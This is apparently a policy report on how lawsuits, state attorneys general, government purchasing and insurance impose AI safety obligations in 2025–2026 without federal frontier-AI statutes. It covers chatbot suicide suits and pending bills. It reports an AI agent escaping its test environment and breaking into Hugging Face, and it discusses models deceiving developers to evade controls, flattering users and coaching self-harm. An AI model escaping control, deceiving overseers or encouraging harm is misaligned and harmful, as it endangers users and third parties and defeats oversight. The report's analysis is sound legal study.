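# AI safety obligations from courts, government purchasing and insurance when legislatures stall

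## What legislatures have left undone and what counts as an obligation

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Few statutes anywhere set safety rules for them, and in the United States no federal statute does. But people injured by a model can still sue, and state attorneys general and federal agencies have powers under older laws on consumer protection, charities and exports. Government departments set terms in their contracts to buy AI, and insurers choose which losses to cover, at what price and on what conditions. In 2025 and 2026, plaintiffs, officials and insurers tried all of these methods on AI companies, mostly in the United States.

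### Congress in December 2026

Congress has legislated on AI, but not on the safety of frontier models. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. A bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Federal policy has rested mainly on executive orders and voluntary pledges (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026), including the White House Accord that six companies signed in September.

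Three bills would change this. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The oldest of the three proposals is the FRONTIER Act. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it in July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it in September. Under the July version, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on its risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both counted over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. A developer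 with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, which Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original, has not formally joined. Hashim et al. rank the act the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

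Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which developers could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, including internal use. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, promise "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

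Developers have also drafted legislation. On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. It would require testing, disclosure, independent evaluation and a security programme. Hashim objected in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. His article is a polemic, but he credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that break containment. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic promised a revision after the backlash.

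Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers almost at once. Even if the president signed it on the day the new Congress met, the rest would not take effect until the middle of 2028.

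### California, New York and the European Union

Some legislatures have acted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has a related measure, SB 315.

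After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have let the attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm, state legislators moved away from liability and toward transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. The resulting laws mostly require developers to write a safety plan and follow it, but largely let them decide what the plan contains.

The reporting duty also has a gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with a June 2026 federal draft and noted that the state definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or bodily injury, while the federal draft's did not. California makes an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outside that exception, an AI agent could escape its developer's control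 and break into another company's servers, and the developer would have no clear duty to report it under SB 53 if nobody was injured. The July FRONTIER text would count any loss of control as an incident.

The European Union has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, but the Act's duties on frontier developers have applied since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, and the EU adopted a delay in 2026. The frontier duties apply to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These companies must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find,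 protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have helped injured people with the hardest part of seeking compensation, which is proving that a fault in a system they could not inspect caused their injury. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed the causal link. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and eases proof for people who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data, but does not cover purely financial loss.

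### Preemption and liability shields

A legislature can also weaken the other channels without replacing them. Congress, for example, can pass a statute that preempts state law, meaning that federal law displaces it. An agency can also preempt state law within the powers Congress gave it, but a president cannot do so by executive order.

That limit shaped the executive order on state AI laws that President Trump signed in December 2025. A few months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considers onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with listed laws. It also called for a federal statute to preempt state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety and states' own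 purchasing of AI. This pressure affects laws like SB 53 but not federal contracts, insurance terms, or negligence suits, which rest on law that doesn't mention AI.

Congress's attempts have narrowed over 2026. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers train, evaluate and release frontier models, but states could still have regulated deceptive practices and product liability. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* gives a similar account and adds that laws on companion chatbots would survive. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it worse than nothing because it would preempt state laws.

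The July FRONTIER text narrowed the preemption of state law to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, pointed out that preemption would start immediately and never expire, while the federal audit market meant to replace state rules would take years to build. The November versions dropped the approach. None of the three bills now before Congress preempts stronger state laws.

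The July wording still matters because a later Congress could bring it back. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, laws protecting minors, and state purchasing rules. Injury suits would continue. California's rule that a defendant cannot escape liability by blaming an AI's autonomy would also survive, because it concerns none of the three subjects the bill would preempt. Court-ordered remedies are harder to classify. Suppose a state attorney general wins a consumer-protection case and the judge orders the developer to hire outside auditors for its catastrophic-risk practices. The law behind the order applies to every business, but the order imposes an audit duty on one AI developer. The text forbids states to enforce an "order, or other requirement" of that kind, so the developer could reasonably argue that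 the order is preempted.

Another clause in the same text would make the bill's emergency power the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lieu says that in 2026 the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models. Under the July text, an export order based substantially on imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable. An order based on ordinary foreign-policy grounds might survive, and lawyers would dispute which grounds applied. Anthropic's draft would have restricted the states further, stopping their legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. That would have ruled out injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, in the cases where they would matter most, with less effect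 on damages awarded after the fact.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would shield an AI developer from civil suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use its product, provided the developer publishes technical documentation about the model. The shield would not apply to a family's suit over what a chatbot told their child. A broader shield would end most damages suits and reduce demand for liability insurance, because a company that nobody can sue has little reason to buy it. Government purchasing terms and export controls would still apply.

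Recent federal proposals mostly go the other way. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). But even supporters of liability have left it vague. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a federal blueprint that keeps liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor", and found that it offers only a single principle and that a workable standard has yet to be written.

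### Duties, conditions and costs

People call very different things obligations. It helps to separate them by what a company must do to get out.

- A duty binds the developer whether or not it agrees, and a court enforces it. Example: a judge orders a developer to pay a user's family because it failed to take reasonable care.
- A condition binds only a developer that wants something in return. Example: an agency will buy a model only if its own staff can test it first.
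- A cost leaves every choice open and makes one of them dearer. Example: an insurer doubles the premium of a developer that skips outside testing.

A company can avoid a government contract's conditions by declining the contract, and it can pay a higher insurance premium rather than change its practices. The pressure to comply therefore depends on how much the company wants the contract or how large the premium is relative to its revenue. For the richest developers, the premium may make little difference.

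The categories can also turn into one another. A condition becomes a duty once both sides sign the contract, because the buyer can then sue for breach. A safety promise on a company's website starts in none of the three categories, but it can become the basis of a deceptive-practice case if it misleads customers. Under SB 53, a published framework binds the developer that wrote it. Damages are a duty for the company that loses in court and a cost for every competitor that adjusts its plans after reading the judgment.

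### Four questions for each channel

- Who can start it? A channel that any injured person can use does not depend on a government's priorities. One that needs a cabinet secretary does.
- What must that person prove? Showing that a model caused a particular death is a different task from showing that a company's advertising was false.
- What can the court, agency or counterparty order? Money, a change in the product, access for inspectors and a halt to training are far apart in their effect.
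- Does it act before harm? For damage that no payment could repair, this question outweighs the others.

The July FRONTIER bill offers a purpose-built response, an emergency order that could be issued before any injury had occurred. Only the Secretary of Commerce could issue it, but licensed evaluators would have to refer a model within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination, while a final order would require a written finding, and the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order at a hearing. The order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days, with penalties of up to $10 million a day.

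Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. An ordinary damages suit differs even more from the emergency order, because any injured person can bring one, but only after the injury.

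### The risks

The channels matter here for their reach over frontier risks, the serious dangers that come from the most capable models:

- Help with a biological attack: a model gives someone the assistance they lacked to make or release a pathogen.
- Help with a cyber attack: a model finds weaknesses in computer systems for an attacker, or exploits them itself on the attacker's instructions.
- Loss of control: an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, acts outside the limits its developer set, and the developer does not stop it in time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 2026 when it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
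- Theft of a model: an outsider copies its weights, the numbers that training produced, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards.
- Correlated failure: one flaw in a widely used model causes losses at many organisations together.

This report uses harm to individual users as a comparison case. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager may do terrible damage, but there is a known victim, a record of the conversation and a family with standing to sue. Courts have long experience with similar injuries, so if courts, government purchasing or insurance struggles with these cases, it will probably do worse with a stolen model or an engineered pathogen.

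In the July FRONTIER text, legislators define catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. That definition fits correlated failures poorly. If a coding model wrote the same security hole into the software of ten thousand firms, and criminals then robbed them one by one over a year, total losses could exceed $1 billion without any single incident coming close.

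## Injury suits against AI developers

Anyone injured by a product can sue its maker without waiting for an official to act. By early September 2026, people had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, according to NPR's count in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Most of the suits were about OpenAI's ChatGPT. The plaintiffs rely mainly on tort law, which lets courts award damages for civil wrongs. Judges developed most of it in cases about carriages, drugs and cars, and they are now deciding how it applies to chatbots.

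### Negligence, step by step

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. As the law firm Tyson & Mendes recounts in *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself and even instructed him. One of their claims is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed care. To win that claim, they must prove four things.

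The plaintiffs must first show that OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care. A company that sells to the public normally owes its customers this duty, but courts have hesitated to hold anyone liable for another person's suicide. The usual exceptions involve custody, as when a hospital has confined a patient.

The plaintiff must next prove breach, which means that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have. Judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula in 1947. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a filter that ends conversations about suicide methods would cost $2 million a year and prevent, on average, one death every two years. If a jury valued a death at $10 million, P × L would be $5 million a year and leaving the filter out would be negligent. Juries rarely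 get such clear numbers. For an engineered pandemic, L is enormous and experts disagree about P by orders of magnitude, so applying the formula would mostly mean having them argue about P in court.

OpenAI has fought hardest on causation. The parents must show that Adam would not have died without the breach, and that his death was a foreseeable enough result of it. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts years before he used it (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Later plaintiffs seem to have chosen their facts with this defense in mind. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the families, describes 15-year-old Mathias Habib as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness, and says a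 police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his suicide.

Finally, the plaintiff must have suffered damage that the law compensates. Death and injury qualify, but financial loss without any injury or property damage often doesn't. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak in Los Angeles recover the income they lost when residents moved away. Under the same rule, relatives of people who died in a pathogen release could sue a developer, but most of the shops and airlines that the outbreak closed could not. Many victims of a cyberattack would face the same obstacle.

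Courts often look to industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but custom does not settle the question. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand's court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. A developer that tests its models as its rivals do can therefore still lose if the whole industry tests too little.

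If a company violates its published safety policy, a plaintiff can argue that the company knew of the danger and had a workable precaution, while a company that followed its policy can cite that as evidence of care. Courts generally don't treat the policy itself as the legal standard, because a company that promised more would then face stricter law than one that promised nothing. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, which will give plaintiffs much more of this evidence.

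In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge took the company's extensive work on reducing false outputs as showing that it had not been negligent, and found that its warnings would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact. The ruling comes from one trial court and concerns only injury to reputation, but it gives developers a reason to document their safety work.

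### Defective design and missing warnings

Product liability offers a second route. Under strict product liability, the jury examines the product rather than the maker's conduct, so a careful company can still be liable for a defective design. Courts use two tests for a design defect.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary customer would expect. The Raines plead this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test works well for a car that explodes while parked, but nobody has settled what an ordinary customer expects of a chatbot after four hundred messages about despair.

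Under the risk-benefit test, jurors weigh a design's dangers against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. In many states, the plaintiff must present that safer design. California's rule has been more favorable to plaintiffs since 1978. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the maker, which also holds the test results, must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

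The plaintiffs' lawyers in the ChatGPT cases object to features that OpenAI could plausibly have left out. Their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike shows of empathy, a tendency to flatter and agree, and prompts that keep the user talking. A safer alternative is easy to imagine because it is the same chatbot without those features. The argument would be harder to make about biological weapons, where the safer design might be a model that refuses a wide range of questions about viruses. The developer would call vaccine researchers to testify about how such refusals hinder their work.

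A failure-to-warn claim requires a danger that the maker knew or should have known about, and a warning that would have made a difference. It fails if the customer ignored the label or already understood the risk. It also does little for a bystander, who never sees the label.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major ruling came in a case against a smaller company, Character Technologies, which ran Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded it in April 2023, when the company rated it suitable for 12-year-olds. He spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and also talked to one that posed as a licensed therapist. He withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. His human therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In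 February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and told a character that he could "come home" to her right away. The chatbot urged him to come home, and moments later he shot himself.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go forward on 21 May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death.

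Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to check ages, its human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within the app. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says she treated the language model as a product, which goes further than her wording. The distinction would matter after a misuse attack. Instructions for making a pathogen are content, so a suit over the instructions alone would fail under her reasoning. But she counted a missing content filter as a design choice, so a victim could sue over the safeguard that should have blocked the instructions.

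Conway rejected the argument that the company had anything like custody of Sewell. She found a duty under a broader Florida rule, which requires a defendant who creates and can control a foreseeable "zone of risk" to take precautions.

The judge also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied specialised computing power that the app could not have existed without. If true, that could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component, and for knowingly assisting the app's developer, since Google's staff had studied the dangers of a similar model. A frontier developer that supplies a model for someone else's app can expect to face the same argument.

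Conway put off deciding whether chatbot output is speech, gave Garcia time to show that the court had jurisdiction over the founders, and did not address Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from suits over what their users post. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. No higher court reviewed these rulings because Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia and four other families in January 2026, promising new safety features for minors, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

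On 12 October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had entered bankruptcy and would seek a buyer. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) also points to its trouble earning revenue, so the suits may not have caused the bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally freezes suits against the bankrupt company and leaves its victims to seek payment alongside other creditors, but it does not normally protect a solvent co-defendant. The ruling on Google may therefore be the most valuable part of the case for anyone with an unpaid claim.

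### Raine and the coordinated cases

The Raine case has moved more slowly than its early start suggested. On 3 February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court combined it with 11 other suits for joint handling and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI supported the plan, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman killed by her son. Coordination lets one judge rule on shared questions and one team of lawyers search the company's documents, which spares families the cost of doing it alone, but families with older cases have to wait for newer ones.

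By August the case had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits, which they expect to be added to the group, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Nine states have sued OpenAI separately.

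The alleged injuries have also become more varied. The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A North Carolina couple say that Google's Gemini, which came on their 13-year-old's school laptop, coached her in planning suicide (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*).

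No chatbot developer had been found liable for an injury at trial by the start of December 2026. Garcia ended in a settlement, and the coordinated California cases remain in pretrial proceedings.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars treating an online service provider as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a Facebook post can therefore sue the poster but usually not Facebook. OpenAI has invoked Section 230 against the Raines and has also argued that Adam misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use (Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*).

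A Section 230 defence is difficult because the statute covers content provided by someone else, and nobody else wrote ChatGPT's replies. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the statute, told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that it would be no defence for content ChatGPT creates, as quoted in *Reason*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar from the bench that year. A developer can answer that a model recombines text from millions of other authors in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine assembles excerpts. That argument is reasonable when a chatbot quotes a web page, but weak when it tells a particular teenager what to do.

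Courts have so far been reluctant to dismiss AI cases on this ground, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). A company that fails to get a case dismissed early can usually raise the defence again once the facts are clearer, so Stan (2026) overstates the position in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* by saying that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots.

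The First Amendment defence has more legal support. For decades courts have dismissed suits that blamed a suicide or murder on a film, song or game, and Character Technologies relied on those cases, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. The company also argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbots' words, whoever or whatever produced them. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, but she wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Speech has to express something, and she drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves decisions to a language model.

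Conway said that she was not prepared to decide on the defence "at this stage", although AWKO Law says that she rejected it entirely. The free-speech advocacy group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls her analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because people read chatbot answers for the ideas in them, and a reader's interest in an idea does not obviously depend on who wrote the sentence.

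Even if AI output is speech, some suits would survive. A rule that a company must check its customers' ages regulates conduct more than words. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, because its detailed instructions had helped the murderer. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer that trains its model to refuse such requests would not concede that intent, so the precedent helps victims of an AI-assisted attack less than it first appears to.

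### What juries have done with similar products

Juries have already decided cases about driver-assistance software and social media, where the arguments overlap with those about chatbots.

In 2019 a Tesla driver in Florida who was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver admitted fault, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The plaintiffs' expert had recovered crash data that Tesla said it could not find, and the data became central to the trial.

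OpenAI's misuse defence looks weaker after *Benavides*. The jury split the blame between Tesla and the careless driver rather than clearing Tesla, and the people who were awarded damages had never agreed to Tesla's terms. But the case doesn't show how jurors would treat a product that outputs only words.

The social-media cases more closely resemble the suits against AI developers. In March 2026 juries in New Mexico and California found social-media companies liable for harm to young users, as Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports. New Mexico's attorney general won $375 million in civil penalties from Meta, and a young woman in Los Angeles won $6 million from Meta and YouTube. Her lawyers blamed features the companies had built, such as endless scrolling and beauty filters, rather than particular posts, according to Futurism. Both companies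 said they would appeal. Lawyers in the ChatGPT cases have framed their claims in much the same way, so those claims would also be damaged if an appeals court overturned the Los Angeles verdict on free-speech grounds.

Causation is still contested in the next round of California social media trials. The companies want jurors to hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes (Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*). Similarly, OpenAI wants jurors in the Raine case to hear about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts.

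### When the victim never used the chatbot

Someone who dies in an AI-assisted attack will usually be a stranger to the developer. Courts have long been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime unless the defendant had a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. In the best-known exception, the California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist who concludes that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Several courts are now considering whether a chatbot company can be in a similar position.

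On 10 February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier and had considered alerting the police but did not. The family of Maya Gebala, a badly wounded 12-year-old, sued in British Columbia in March, alleging that OpenAI knew of a planned mass attack. Lee notes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI* that Canadian law already recognises a duty to warn people of a danger one controls. No Canadian court has said whether this duty covers a technology company that identified a threatening user but judged the threat to be below its internal threshold for action. That threshold could become the central evidence that the company breached its duty.

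Victims have since sued in California as well, where they can seek broader remedies without British Columbia's caps on damages (Mach, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, 2026). In September, OpenAI asked a judge to send those suits back to Canada, arguing that the relevant police officers, mental-health workers and school officials are there, beyond the reach of a California subpoena (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The motion also previews a defence on the merits, that many other people had a chance to stop the attack.

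A duty to report would give companies a reason to monitor users less if liability depended on what they had noticed. If it depended instead on what they should have noticed, they would have a reason to read more private conversations and report many harmless people to the police. A court could reduce both effects by limiting the duty to cases like Tumbler Ridge, where staff had already reviewed a specific user.

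The widow of one of the two people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has raised the First Amendment as a defense, and she argued in reply that it does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida law favors her claim because its zone-of-risk rule does not depend on a relationship with the victim, and its courts have let foreseeable bystanders sue over defective products since 1976.

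First County Bank's state-court case raises the same issue on a smaller scale. The estate of the son, who killed his mother and then himself, has a parallel suit in federal court, where Emily Lyons alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal suit in favour of the state case, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

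In one case, a third party obtained protection before more serious harm occurred. In April 2026, a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do it again. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May (Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order required little of it, but the private suit produced an injunction within days. This was possible because the woman knew who threatened her and which account he used. The future victims of a pathogen release would not have that information.

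If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen and a court accepted that the developer owed the victims a duty of care, the victims would still have to prove that the model supplied something the attacker could not have found in a library. The best evidence would be the chat logs, which a court can order the developer to hand over. If the attacker ran a stolen copy of the model on private computers, there might be no logs.

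### Product changes that followed suits

Companies have changed their chatbots while these cases were pending, and plaintiffs' lawyers tend to take credit for the changes. The timing supports that claim for some changes but not for others.

| Change | Timing | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI drops its rating for ages 12 and over | About August 2024, two months before Garcia sued | Sewell had died that February, so the company may have expected a suit |
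| Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources and guardrails for children | October 2024, the day Garcia sued | Work of this kind takes longer than a day, so it began earlier |
| OpenAI withdraws an overly flattering version of ChatGPT | April 2025, four months before the Raines sued | OpenAI itself called the update disingenuous |
| OpenAI adds parental controls | September 2025, within five weeks of the Raine suit | A federal inquiry into companion chatbots and a Senate hearing the same month |
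| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025, with Garcia and related suits pending | The same inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots and a Senate bill to ban them for minors |
| OpenAI agrees to refer more threatening users to the police | February 2026, before the first Tumbler Ridge suit | Direct pressure from the Canadian government |

Of OpenAI's changes, the parental controls are the most likely to have resulted from litigation. OpenAI promised them in a post on the day the Raines sued, and repeated the promise with a timetable a week later. But the suit also drew news coverage, which led senators to get involved, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it acted because of legal pressure or embarrassment. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update months before the Raines sued, so their suit did not cause the withdrawal. The withdrawal came less than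 three weeks after Adam's death, according to Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026).

The law of evidence makes such changes less risky for a defendant. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was negligent earlier, because companies would otherwise hesitate to fix anything. California's courts do allow it in strict-liability cases, reasoning that a mass manufacturer will not leave a dangerous product unrepaired just to keep evidence of the repair from a jury. The lawyers in the San Francisco cases can demand OpenAI's internal emails, which would show why the company acted when it did.

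## State attorneys general using consumer-protection and charity law

Every US state forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Its attorney general enforces the ban and can sue an AI developer without proving how any one person died. Attorneys general also supervise charities, and two of them had unusual power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company.

### From subpoena to court order

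An attorney general usually starts a consumer-protection case with an investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents before anyone has sued it. Families have no such power, so the Raines had to sue OpenAI before they could demand its emails.

On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. According to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), the states wanted records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and the elderly, and ChatGPT's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

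Alabama sent its own subpoena to OpenAI in August, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fifteen states had already sent a letter demanding that OpenAI stop the tests behind the break-in until it could show that it had them under control (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Unlike the letter, the subpoena legally required OpenAI to respond.

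If the documents support a case, the state files a complaint, often with a private law firm doing much of the work. Iowa's attorney general asked for permission to hire a firm on a contingent fee, which is a share of whatever the state recovers (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Retention of Special Counsel*). This arrangement lets a small office afford to fight a very rich company, but it gives the firm more reason to bargain for money than for safety terms, which earn it nothing.

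Most large cases settle. The parties usually write the terms into a consent judgment, which a judge signs and can enforce by holding the company in contempt. When the three largest US drug distributors settled the states' opioid claims in 2022, they agreed to pay for a shared database of drug shipments and an independent monitor to check their compliance. A similar settlement with an AI developer could give an outside expert access to its test results, which California's SB 53 does not provide.

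### Deception and unfairness

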